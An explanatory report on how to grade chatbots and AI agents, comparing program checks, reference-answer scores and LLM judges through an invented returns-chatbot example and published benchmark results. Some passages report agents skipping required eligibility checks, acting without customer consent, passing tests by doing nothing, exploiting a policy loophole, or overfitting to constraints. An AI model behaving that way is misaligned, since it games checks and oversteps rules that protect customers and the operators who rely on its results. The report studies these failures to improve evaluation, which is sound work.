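# When to use a language model to grade a chatbot, and when simpler methods are enough

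## Conversational systems and the four ways to grade them

A conversational system, or chatbot, is a program that answers people in ordinary language over one or more turns. Most new ones run on a large language model, which has learned to produce text from a very large body of examples. Many can also act during the conversation, such as by looking up an order, issuing a refund or passing the customer to a member of staff. Developers tend to call these systems agents. Someone has to find out which replies are good and which fail, both before release and afterwards, when customers depend on the system.

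Developers can grade a chatbot in four ways. A program check applies a fixed rule, such as a word limit. A score against a reference answer measures how closely a reply matches one that somebody wrote in advance. Human graders read the conversation and give a verdict. A second language model can do the same, following written criteria and instructions (the rubric). The MT-Bench paper of 2023 made this last method standard under the name LLM-as-a-judge. In this report, "judge" means the grading model, not a human grader.

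Most teams mix these methods. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 31 practitioners about how they grade their deployed AI agents. Respondents could give more than one answer, and 74% relied on people, 52% used a judge and 42% used rule-based checks. The sample is small, but in the study's interviews, every team that used a judge also had people review part of the output.

### Why conversations are hard to grade

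One message can have many good replies, so a score that counts words shared with a single reference answer can be low for a good reply. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) gives the example of someone reporting a break-in. If the reference answer is "When was the break-in?", then "Was anything stolen?" will score poorly, although it is just as sensible a question.

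Some faults appear only over several turns. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions a cat early on and, more than 40 turns later, asks for flowers for the home. The model suggests lilies, which are toxic to cats. Anyone who read only the last message and the reply would find nothing wrong. The researchers also labelled 1,875 conversations from a large Chinese chatbot, all drawn from a pool of likely problem cases, and found a substantive fault in 1,354. Of those, 643 (47.5%) involved mishandling earlier turns, such as forgetting a constraint or using a price the user had since revised. The pool was too selective to show how often chatbots fail in ordinary use, but the results suggest that a grader who sees one reply at a time would struggle to catch a large share of the failures.

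Pressure from the user can build up in the same way. To test for sycophancy, meaning unwarranted agreement or flattery, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had a simulated user push eight current models towards a favoured answer over five messages. Of the failures that the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply. If failures were spread evenly over the five replies, 80% would come after the first, so the build-up is smaller than the 94% figure suggests. A test that stopped after one reply would still have missed nearly all of the cited failures.

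Researchers disagree about the cause of such failures. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that performance drops by an average of 39% when a task is spread over several turns instead of given in full in one message. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and how the model interprets it, rather than to a lack of ability. Under either explanation, the grader needs to see the earlier turns.

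The other difficulty is that a conversation can have effects outside the text. A booking bot may write that it has booked a flight, but Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk in which the bot could issue a refund without the required eligibility check. Its reply was then identical to the reply after a proper refund, so no person or model that saw only the request and the reply could have told the two apart. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer. The agent has no tool that can issue one, so a confirmation would be wrong, however polite and clear it was.

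How a conversation looks can be a poor guide to whether the chatbot handled it correctly. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives two real examples from a food-delivery company's refund chatbot. In the first, a frustrated customer never learns the status of a refund and sees an order card from the wrong restaurant. It took two rounds of review to settle that the chatbot was correct, because it had not identified the order and the company's procedure then allowed it only to ask the customer to pick the order from a list. In the second, a confirmed failure, the customer tells the chatbot that it has the wrong order. The chatbot acknowledges this, but its next card still shows the old order, and the conversation ends in a transfer to staff before anyone has checked the right one.

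### A returns chatbot with six criteria

An invented example keeps these difficulties in one place. An online shop runs a chatbot that handles returns, and the shop wants each conversation to meet six criteria:

- The reply is under 150 words.
- The refund in the shop's records matches policy.
- The bot gives the correct return deadline.
- The policy text supports the bot's claims.
- The bot treats an angry customer with tact.
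- The bot remembers earlier turns and hands over to a person when it should.

Several of these reflect real failures or real rules. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a retail bot offers to refund $989.70 to a customer's Mastercard, although the customer had paid with a gift card and the policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card on file. As for deadlines, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records that Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after his grandmother's death, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare retroactively, which the airline did not permit. CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* reports that the bot gave him 90 days from the issue of the ticket and that the tribunal awarded him $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation.

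From January 1, 2027, California will require large businesses in the state to try to connect customers using a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes or else call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue (FKKS, *California legislation end of session check in*).

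### The four graders on one exchange

Suppose the shop takes back damaged goods within 30 days of delivery and refunds the original payment method as soon as the customer reports the damage. A customer ordered a lamp on May 27 and paid $45 with a gift card. The lamp arrived cracked on May 31. She writes that nobody answered her first two messages, and asks how long she has to return the lamp and where her money is. The bot replies, "I am sorry about the lamp. You can return it within 30 days of your order, and I have refunded $45 to your Visa card."

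A program check counts 25 words and passes the reply on length. A second check compares the refund record with the order record and fails the refund because one lists a Visa card and the other a gift card. Both verdicts are exact and cost almost nothing to run. A program that searched the reply for "30 days" would do worse, because it would find the phrase and pass the reply even though its deadline is wrong.

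To score the bot against a reference answer, the shop first writes the reply it wanted: "You can return the lamp within 30 days of delivery, and I have refunded $45 to your gift card." The bot's reply contains 17 of these 19 words. The two missing words are "delivery" and "gift", the two details the bot got wrong. A correct reply could be worded differently: "Your gift card has its $45 back. Please post the lamp to us no later than 30 June." That reply contains only 8 of the 19 words, so a simple word count scores the wrong reply much higher.

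A human grader, such as a supervisor who knows the policy, fails the reply on the deadline because the 30 days run from delivery. She probably fails it on tact too, because the apology ignores two unanswered messages, though another supervisor might find it acceptable. Neither can tell from the text that the refund went to the wrong place, because the customer never mentioned the gift card.

A judge given the policy, the conversation and a rubric can reach the same verdict on the deadline. It can also try to grade tact, which the program can't do because there is nothing to count. Like the supervisor, the judge can't check the refund unless the developers also supply the shop's records.

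No single grader covers all six criteria, so developers choose a grader for each one. In Anthropic's example of a refund for a frustrated customer, a judge assesses empathy, the clarity of the explanation and whether the policy supports the reply. Programs check that the refund exists, that the bot verified the customer's identity, that the amount is at most $100 and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. Anthropic generally advises using program checks where possible and a judge where necessary, with people validating the results.

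### What a judge receives and returns

A judge takes in a description of the task, one or more criteria, the item to grade and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a result, often with an explanation and occasionally with suggestions for improvement. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, set out this scheme, which they take from an earlier survey. Applied to the deadline criterion and the cracked lamp, the usual formats look like this:

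| Format | What the judge receives | What the judge returns |
|---|---|---|
| Single grading | Rubric, policy text, conversation with the bot's reply | "Fail": the policy counts 30 days from delivery, not from the order |
| Pairwise grading | Rubric, policy text, conversation, and two candidate replies: A (the bot's) and B (the one with the date 30 June) | "B": only B gives the correct deadline |
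| Grading against a reference answer | Rubric, conversation with the bot's reply, the shop's reference answer | "Fail": the reply and the reference give different starting points for the 30 days |

Single grading can return a number instead of a pass or fail. The judge that Pulipaka and colleagues used reads a whole conversation and gives it a score from 1 to 4, with a supporting quotation and a short rationale. Pairwise grading suits a choice between two versions of a chatbot, but it shows only which reply is better, so one reply may still win when both give the wrong deadline. With a reference answer, the judge doesn't have to find the right answer itself, but this helps only as long as the reference is correct and up to date. Developers can also add a reference answer to a pairwise comparison.

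Anthropic suggests two refinements that apply to all of these. The rubric should let the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information, as it would for the lamp refund. Calling the judge separately for each criterion also works better than using one call for all of them.

### Counting a grader's errors

To find out how good a grader is, developers need replies whose true status they already know, usually from the verdicts of people they trust. Take 100 replies from the returns chatbot. Supervisors have found that 20 give a wrong deadline and 80 are good, and a judge has graded the same 100:

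| | Truly failing | Truly good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags as failing | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Judge passes | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A positive is always a reply that the grader flags as failing. The table therefore holds 16 true positives, 8 false positives (good replies with a flag), 4 false negatives (failures that slipped through) and 72 true negatives. Three rates follow from it:

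- **Sensitivity** is the share of truly failing replies that the grader flags: 16 / 20 = 80%.
- **Specificity** is the share of truly good replies that the grader passes: 72 / 80 = 90%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged replies that truly fail: 16 / 24, or about 67%.

A judge's detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate. Mohammadi gave one judge only the customer's request and the bot's final reply, and tested it on four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged. The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs equally often, so its flags did not help identify the faults.

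Unlike the other two rates, precision depends on how common failures are. If only 5 of 100 replies were failing, the same judge would flag 4 of the 5 and 9 or 10 of the 95 good ones, and its precision would fall to about 30%. Failure rates that low are realistic. Jiang and colleagues confirmed faults in between 2% and 6% of test conversations for successive versions of their chatbot.

### The argument for a judge

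The case for using a judge on a given criterion rests on five premises:

1. No program can settle the criterion.
2. The right people can settle it but cannot grade every conversation.
3. The judge agrees with those people well enough.
4. Its errors do not favour one of the systems compared.
5. The remaining error can be measured and allowed for at less cost than more human grading.

Chehbouni and colleagues made a similar list of assumptions researchers make when they use judges: that a judge can stand in for human judgment, is a capable evaluator, scales, and saves money. They think researchers adopted judges before testing these assumptions properly. Their list applies once someone has decided to use a judge, while the five premises also cover the earlier question of whether the criterion needs one.

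Two of the returns chatbot's criteria don't need a language model judge, because a program can count words and compare refund records. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of systems in which people and AI agents work together, likewise uses judges only for what its programs cannot compute from the recorded state. If the shop makes the bot enter the deadline in a separate field, a program can check that field, but the bot might still write something different in its message.

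Grading tact still requires people or a language-model judge. Whether the shop needs the judge depends partly on volume, because two supervisors can read 50 conversations a week but not 10,000. It also depends on whether the supervisors can agree on what counts as tactful. If they can't, the shop has no settled standard for testing a judge. It should resolve that disagreement before buying any grading.

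The same level of agreement with the supervisors may be enough for one purpose but not for another. Suppose the shop is comparing two versions of its bot. A judge that misses a fifth of the failures in both versions, and wrongly flags good replies equally often in both, will understate the gap between them but still tend to rank them correctly. A judge that grades long replies too leniently is a worse problem if one version writes longer replies, because that version can score higher without being better. Grading more conversations won't fix this, because the same error recurs in each one.

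The last premise is that checking the judge takes time and money. Supervisors have to grade some replies themselves to measure the judge's error rates, and again whenever the bot or the policy changes. Suppose the shop could get a good enough estimate of tact from 600 human verdicts alone. If it needs 500 verdicts to check and correct the judge, it saves only 100 and has a second system to maintain. If it needs only 100, the judge is probably worth having.

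## Criteria that a program can check

A criterion is checkable if a program can compute the verdict from the text of the conversation, the bot's tool calls or the resulting state. A tool call is a request that the bot sends to other software, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. The state is what the shop's databases contain after the conversation. The first premise of the case for using a language model as a judge is false for a checkable criterion. Anthropic's developer documentation describes code as the fastest and most reliable grader, though one that lacks nuance.

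| Evidence | A check for the returns chatbot | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The reply is under 150 words | Whether the reply is true |
| Tool calls | The bot looked up the order before it issued the refund | Whether the refund was right |
| State | The refund matches the order, and no other order has changed | What the bot told the customer |

A shop usually needs more than one of these checks. A check on the text would miss both the wrong card in the lamp example and the skipped eligibility check in Mohammadi's support desk. A check on the state would catch the first, and a check on the tool calls would catch the second.

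### Checks on the text

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a test of instruction following that needs neither paid human graders nor a language model as judge. It uses only instructions that a short program can verify, such as writing more than 400 words, mentioning a keyword at least three times or avoiding commas. It leaves out requests such as "write with a funny tone". The test has 541 prompts covering 25 types of instruction.

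IFEval scores replies in two ways. Under strict scoring, the program tests the reply exactly as the model wrote it. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the reply fails because the asterisks that mark the bold text break the match. Loose scoring tests eight versions of the reply: the original, and versions without the formatting marks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these. The reply passes if any version passes. The email would therefore pass, but so would some replies that break the instruction. For example, a 160-word reply would meet a 150-word limit if its first line had 15 words.

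For this reason, Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a supplement. The choice made little difference for GPT-4, which followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring. A shop can choose between the scores based on who or what receives the reply, since stray asterisks rarely bother a customer but can break a program that has to read it.

Neither score measures whether the answer is correct. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of less than 487 words. The sample reply says John Gamgee built it in London in 1876. It passes because it is under the word limit, and it would have passed with any other name.

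By 2025 IFEval had become too easy, and even some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a test of 300 prompts that uses 58 new constraints, each checked by a program. One constraint requires the response to contain two statements for every question. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. The researchers concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of constraint. Those scores are too old to describe current models, but any team that tunes a bot against a fixed set of checks can overfit in the same way, so it should keep some checks back for the final test.

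Pyatkin and colleagues also used such checks in training, rewarding a model each time it met a constraint. One 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, but fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares general replies. Models trained this way tended to put the constraint ahead of the task, for instance when the prompt asked for a tiramisu recipe that used no word twice. A returns bot trained only to stay under 150 words could learn to leave out the deadline.

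Two later tests listed in *VerIF* (2025) extend the method. Multi-IF covers several turns and languages, and SysBench covers the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes an Arabic model, still reports strict and loose scores, but it gives zero to any reply that is incoherent or in the wrong language, however many explicit instructions the reply follows. Researchers use a judge for constraints that code cannot verify. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses programs for IFEval and IFBench and a judge for FollowBench, whose constraints include style and situation.

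A language model judge can make avoidable mistakes when it grades answers that a program could check. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from WebArena, a test of agents that browse the web. The question was how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport, and the correct answer was 63 minutes. The agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, 53 in all, and the judge accepted the answer.

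### Checks on the final state

Checking a refund means looking at the records. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a widely used test of this kind for customer service, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A retail task runs like this:

1. A program loads a fresh database of customers, products and orders. The agent gets a policy document and tools that read or change the database.
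2. A language model plays the customer from instructions that the agent cannot see. In one task she is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both savings.
3. The agent and the simulated customer exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation. She sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls.
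4. A program compares the final database with the expected one. The policy allows one return or exchange per delivered order, so the only change should be the return of the bottle, with the refund going to her credit card. The program also searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". The agent must pass both tests.

The conversation can take any course as long as it reaches the right outcome. This works only if each task has exactly one right outcome, so people have to work on writing the test instead of grading the results. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked the ones with low success rates for ambiguous instructions.

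The state leaves out much of the agent's behavior. Mei Davis's instructions describe her as in debt and sad, but the score does not depend on how the agent treats her. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could issue a return without her explicit consent, which breaks the policy, and still pass. A program could look for a "yes" before the tool call, but it could not easily determine what she was agreeing to.

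### Success every time

A customer service bot has to work reliably, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If a bot succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If eight customers made the same request, there would be a 57% chance that at least one of them got the wrong result.

To estimate pass^k, developers run a task n times, count the successes c, and compute

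pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. The result is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With 9 successes in 10 attempts, pass^8 is 9/45, or 20%. With 10 out of 10 it is 100%. One task therefore gives a very rough estimate, and developers average over many.

The measure can distinguish between bots with the same average success rate. Suppose one bot has a 10% chance of failing each task, while another always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth. Both have a 90% success rate, but their pass^8 scores are 43% and 90%. The second bot is easier to manage, because the shop can send the tasks it never solves to staff. GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 study, solved about 61% of retail tasks on one attempt and had a pass^8 of just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its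 pass^8 would have been about 2%, so its failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks.

### Later versions and current results

The next version, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), gave the simulated customer tools as well. A customer whose phone has no data connection may have to turn off airplane mode, and the agent has to talk her through it. A program then tests whether the phone is connected. Success can also depend on the database, on information in the replies, on particular tool calls, or on whether a statement in ordinary language, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue", is true. Checking such a statement usually takes a judge.

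Sierra, the company behind the series, released *τ³-Bench* in March 2026, adding voice calls and a banking domain. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the banking tasks, in which the agent has to find the rules in 698 documents before it can act. The tasks are still graded by checking the database. The best model tested, GPT-5.2, solved 25.5% of tasks, and no model had a pass^4 above 13.4%. Giving the agent the right documents raised the best score only to 39.7%, so most of the difficulty lay in applying the rules.

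Newer models do very well in the older domains. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) adapted three of those domains for Japan and repaired faulty tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved 90.7% of airline tasks, 84.5% of retail tasks and 99.4% of phone-support tasks. Part of the retail grading now uses a judge.

As agents improve, the simulated customer accounts for more of the remaining errors. Barres and colleagues found an error rate of 40% for simulated retail customers, including 12% with critical errors. The rate was 16% for phone support, where the tools constrain what the customer can do. Yano and colleagues had a judge sort the failures of GLM-5.2, a strong open model. The program had marked 63 of its retail trials as failures, and the judge attributed 36 of them to the simulated customer and 23 to the agent.

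Simulated customers may also behave unlike real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares them with people on τ-bench's 165 tasks and reports differences in behaviour, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that they are unreliable proxies for human users. A chatbot that scores well in simulation may therefore do less well with real customers, even though the database check is exact.

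### How program checks go wrong

The most common fault is rejecting a correct answer because of its form. Anthropic describes a grader for the CORE-Bench test that marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Some of the test's tasks were also ambiguous, and others were impossible to reproduce exactly. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, then 95% after Anthropic fixed the faults it had found and gave the model a less restrictive set-up.

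Sebastian Raschka, who writes about building language models, recommends comparing the required fields of structured data instead of raw strings, and allowing a tolerance for numbers. Developers should also decide which differences to ignore before they see the model's mistakes, or they may excuse whatever their own bot does. A string search can accept a wrong answer that contains the right characters, as the search for "30 days" did. A search for "45" would pass a reply that refuses to refund the $45.

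An agent can also pass by doing nothing. Some τ-bench customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is that the database stays unchanged. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that stopped immediately. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, while GPT-4o passed 35.2% of the airline tasks. An agent that printed all the data did slightly better, with 40% and 9.6%, because some tasks only required a short piece of text to appear in the reply. The idle agent does the same thing every time, so its pass^8 on the airline tasks is also 38%.

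The returns shop would have the same problem with a customer who asks for a refund after the deadline. No refund should appear in the records, so a bot that crashed would pass. The check should also require that the bot looked up the order and sent a reply. Running a bot that does nothing through the whole test is an easy way to find such gaps.

Yano and colleagues found a related fault in τ-bench's scoring. The software treated an empty reply as a technical error, retried up to three times, and then left the trial out of the results. Under this rule, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 93.3% on the English airline tasks, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 85.3%. When the researchers counted empty and malformed replies as failures, the small model scored 28.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 87.3%. The fourth premise, that errors should not favour one of the systems compared, therefore applies to programs as well as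 judges. A program's faults are easier to trace, though, because anyone can read the rule, correct it and grade the old conversations again.

Sometimes an agent finds a solution that the test's designers did not foresee. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy in a τ²-bench flight-booking task. Its solution was better for the customer but failed the test as written. The policy in the original τ-bench shows how a loophole can arise. It forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket, but lets any customer pay to upgrade to a better cabin, where tickets can be changed. An agent could upgrade the ticket and then change the flight. The airline has to decide whether that is clever service or an abuse of the rules. If it approves, the test needs a second acceptable outcome.

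For the same reason, Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced rather than the exact steps it took. The exception is a step that matters in itself. The shop may not care whether its bot looks up the customer or the order first, but it needs the bot to check who is asking before paying a refund.

Finally, the expected answer can be wrong. According to Princeton's leaderboard page for *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, such as incorrect answers or contradictory policies. Sierra has since corrected many tasks, but Yano and colleagues still found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer's instructions did not specify which of several cards to use, so success depended on luck. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.8% on six faulty airline tasks and 77.8% on the repaired Japanese versions. When a capable bot keeps failing the same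 task, developers should check whether the task is faulty.

### Two hard cases for the returns chatbot

Checking the criterion "The bot gives the correct return deadline" is mostly arithmetic. For the cracked lamp, counting from delivery gives June 30, but the bot counted from the order and got June 26. A program can calculate both dates, provided it can identify what the bot promised.

The most reliable solution is to have the bot write a placeholder instead of the date. The shop's software then calculates the deadline and fills it in. This avoids the mismatch that a separate field allows. A second check can flag any reply in which the bot adds a date or a number of days itself.

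If the shop doesn't want to require set wording, a program can search for dates and for phrases such as "30 days from delivery", and convert each to a calendar date. It should return "unknown" for anything it cannot convert, such as "a month or so after it reached you". Suppose 1,000 replies mention a deadline and the program can convert 900 of them. Only the other 100 need a judge or a person, which cuts judge calls by 90%. Supervisors should still read a sample of the 900, because the program could misread a sentence like "the 30 June deadline does not apply to you".

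The deadline is easier to check in test conversations. The developers choose the delivery date and have the simulated customer ask for the deadline, so they know the right answer in advance and can count a missing date as a failure. In a live conversation, the program would first have to work out whether the customer had asked.

A program can check whether the bot handed a customer over to a person, because a handover is a tool call and appears in the log, but the log doesn't show whether the bot should have done so. Under the retail policy in τ-bench, the agent must transfer customers if and only if their request is outside what it can do, and somebody still has to decide which requests those are. A transfer also leaves the database unchanged, so when the right outcome is no change, comparing databases can't distinguish a needless handover from a proper refusal.

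In a test, a supervisor can make that decision beforehand by writing each case and recording whether the bot should hand over the customer. A program then compares this record with the log. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, so if supervisors disagree about a case, it should stay out of the test until they have clarified the policy. The test also needs cases in which the bot should carry on. A bot that hands over every customer would score 100% if all 40 cases called for a handover, but 50% if only 20 did. Anthropic had to balance its web search tests in the same way, by including questions that the model should answer without searching.

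Live conversations don't have such labels, but the shop can turn parts of the criterion into rules. The bot must hand over when a refund exceeds its limit, when it has twice failed to find an order, or when the customer asks for a person. A program can apply the first two rules exactly. It will miss some requests for a person, because a customer may write "is anybody real there?" without using any of the expected words. No rule covers a customer who has explained the same problem three times in different words but has not asked for a person or hit a limit. A supervisor or a judge has to read the whole conversation to spot her.

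## Scores that compare a reply with a reference answer

A score that compares a reply with a reference answer can sometimes show whether the reply meets a criterion that no fixed rule can check. If the score reliably separates good replies from bad ones, the first premise is false here too, and the shop doesn't need a judge.

### How the scores work

Suppose the reference answer is "You have 30 days". One version of the returns bot writes "Returns are accepted for a month", which the shop counts as correct. Another writes "You have 60 days", which is wrong.

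The strictest score is exact match, which is 1 if the two texts are identical and 0 otherwise. It gives 0 to both the correct reply and the wrong one.

Word-overlap scores give partial credit. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts n-grams, meaning runs of n consecutive words. With equal weights for runs of one to N words, the formula is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N),

where p_n is the share of the reply's n-grams that also occur in the reference. BP is a penalty for short replies. It is 1 if the reply is at least as long as the reference, and exp(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r is the number of words in the reference and c the number in the reply.

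"You have 60 days" shares three of its four words and one of its three two-word runs with the reference. Its score for N = 2 is √(3/4 × 1/3), or 0.5. The correct reply shares no words with the reference and scores 0. BLEU normally uses N = 4, which gives both replies 0 unless the software adds a small constant.

*ROUGE* (2004) introduced a similar family of scores for summaries. One of them, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In this example, the sequence is "You have … days", which contains three of the four words in each text.

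| Reply | Correct? | Exact match | BLEU (N = 2) | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Returns are accepted for a month" | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "You have 60 days" | No | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Both overlap scores rank the wrong reply above the correct one. Extra reference answers help a little. If the shop adds "You can return it within a month", the correct reply's BLEU score rises to 0.22, still less than half the wrong reply's score.

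*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compares the meanings of words instead of their spellings. It uses a language model to turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. It pairs every word in the reference with the most similar word in the reply and averages the similarities. It then does the same in the other direction and combines the two averages. This should help with paraphrases. In the paper's example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

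Embeddings should therefore raise the score of the reply that mentions a month, but they may not lower the score of the one that mentions 60 days. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 widely used embedding models on synthetic financial text and found that they generally struggled with numerical details, such as the difference between 2% and 20%. The study didn't cover BERTScore, but telling "30 days" from "60 days" poses the same difficulty. For a deadline, the date check is safer than any of these scores.

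### How well the scores track human ratings

Researchers borrowed BLEU and ROUGE for chatbots before anyone had thoroughly tested whether the scores matched human ratings of dialogue. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016), Liu, Lowe and colleagues tested this on small talk from Twitter and technical help for users of the Ubuntu operating system. They took 20 conversations of each kind and collected five possible replies to each: one picked at random, three from different dialogue programs and one written by a person. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated the replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers dropped two who agreed poorly with the rest.

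The table gives rank correlations with the human ratings. A correlation of 1 means the score ranks the replies in the same order as people do, and 0 means there is no relationship.

| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (N = 2) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU (N = 4) | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word embeddings | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Half of the volunteers against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

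None of the automatic scores had a statistically significant correlation on Ubuntu. The sample of 100 replies per domain was large enough to detect a strong relationship, but could have missed a weak one. The last row overstates how much individual volunteers agree, because it compares the averages of two groups. Between individual volunteers, the median Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) was about 0.55.

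In one of the failures, a Twitter user writes that she has never felt so sad and asks whether the other person really wants to hear the story. The reference reply offers to listen. The embedding measures gave a high score to a tactless reply, "i'm just so happy for you", which people scored low. Liu and colleagues suspect the score was high because "happy" was close to "welcome", a word in the reference.

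The scores also depended on length. BLEU on single words averaged 0.17 for replies close to the reference in length and 0.10 for replies that differed by six words or more, although people rated the two groups about equally. A bot that writes longer or shorter replies than the person who wrote the references would lose points without being any worse.

On Ubuntu, the embedding scores had no measurable relationship with human ratings, yet they showed clear and statistically significant differences between dialogue programs. A team that looked only at the scores could have confidently picked a winner without good reason, and more data would not have exposed the problem.

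The dialogue programs in the study are long obsolete, but the weakness is in the scoring method, and a good reply that differs from the reference can still get a low score. Small talk is also unusually hard to score this way. Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to work better for systems that only have to put fixed content into words, though they did not test this. A returns bot falls somewhere between small talk and those systems.

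### Where a cheap score is enough

Exact match works when a correct answer has only one accepted form. If the shop tests whether its bot can read an order number out of an email, it only needs to compare the bot's number with the correct one.

Rule-based matching is less reliable for some kinds of short answer. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the answers of 36 models on 15 tasks. The rules correctly graded 94% of answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 89% of multiple-choice answers. Accuracy was only 73% when the model had to find an answer in a passage, largely because correct answers came with extra words. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) also found that, on questions of this kind, exact match and a word-overlap score tracked human verdicts less closely than any of the three judges tested.

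The errors also affected some models more than others. Qwen-3 32B dropped about 18 places out of 36 on the multiple-choice tasks because of how it phrased its answers. Before relying on a matching rule, a team should read a sample of the answers the rule rejects from each system. If nearly all of them are actually wrong, the rule is good enough.

Reference answers work better for testing retrieval. Many chatbots search a set of documents before they reply, and developers can test that search separately. The shop writes 200 customer questions and records which policy passage answers each one. If the right passage is among the first three results for 184 questions, the search has a recall of 92% at three results. A program only has to compare passage numbers, so the wording doesn't matter. *AI Evals*, a guide based on courses for more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, calls BERTScore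 and ROUGE unhelpful for most AI applications but says similarity scores can be useful in search.

High recall doesn't guarantee good replies. In the banking tasks in τ-Knowledge, an agent could have the right documents and still fail most of the time. But low recall shows that the shop needs to repair its search before it spends money on grading the replies.

### BLEU as a training signal

BLEU did much better in a more recent study, *BLEUBERI* (2025). Chang, Kim and colleagues took about 900 instructions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two models. They had strong language models write reference answers, then picked the reply with the higher BLEU score. With five references per instruction, these picks matched users' preferences 74.2% of the time. Always picking the longer reply matched them 65.1% of the time. Two reward models, which are trained on human preferences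 to score replies, reached about 77%.

Several differences from the 2016 study probably explain the better result. The replies were longer, so they shared more facts and formatting with a good reference. When one user asked for the world population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English, the better reply gained points for matching the reference's language headings and the figure "6.1". The references were also better. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72% agreement, while one from a model with half a billion parameters gave 60.9%, worse than always choosing the longer reply.

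The researchers then used BLEU in training. The model wrote several replies to each prompt, and training reinforced those that overlapped most with the reference. They compared this with the same procedure using a reward model. Averaged over four tests, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 34.3 to 44.6 with BLEU and to 45.9 with the reward model. Random rewards gave 35.3, so the gain came from BLEU. Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of outputs without knowing which model had written which. One found the BLEU-trained model at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%.

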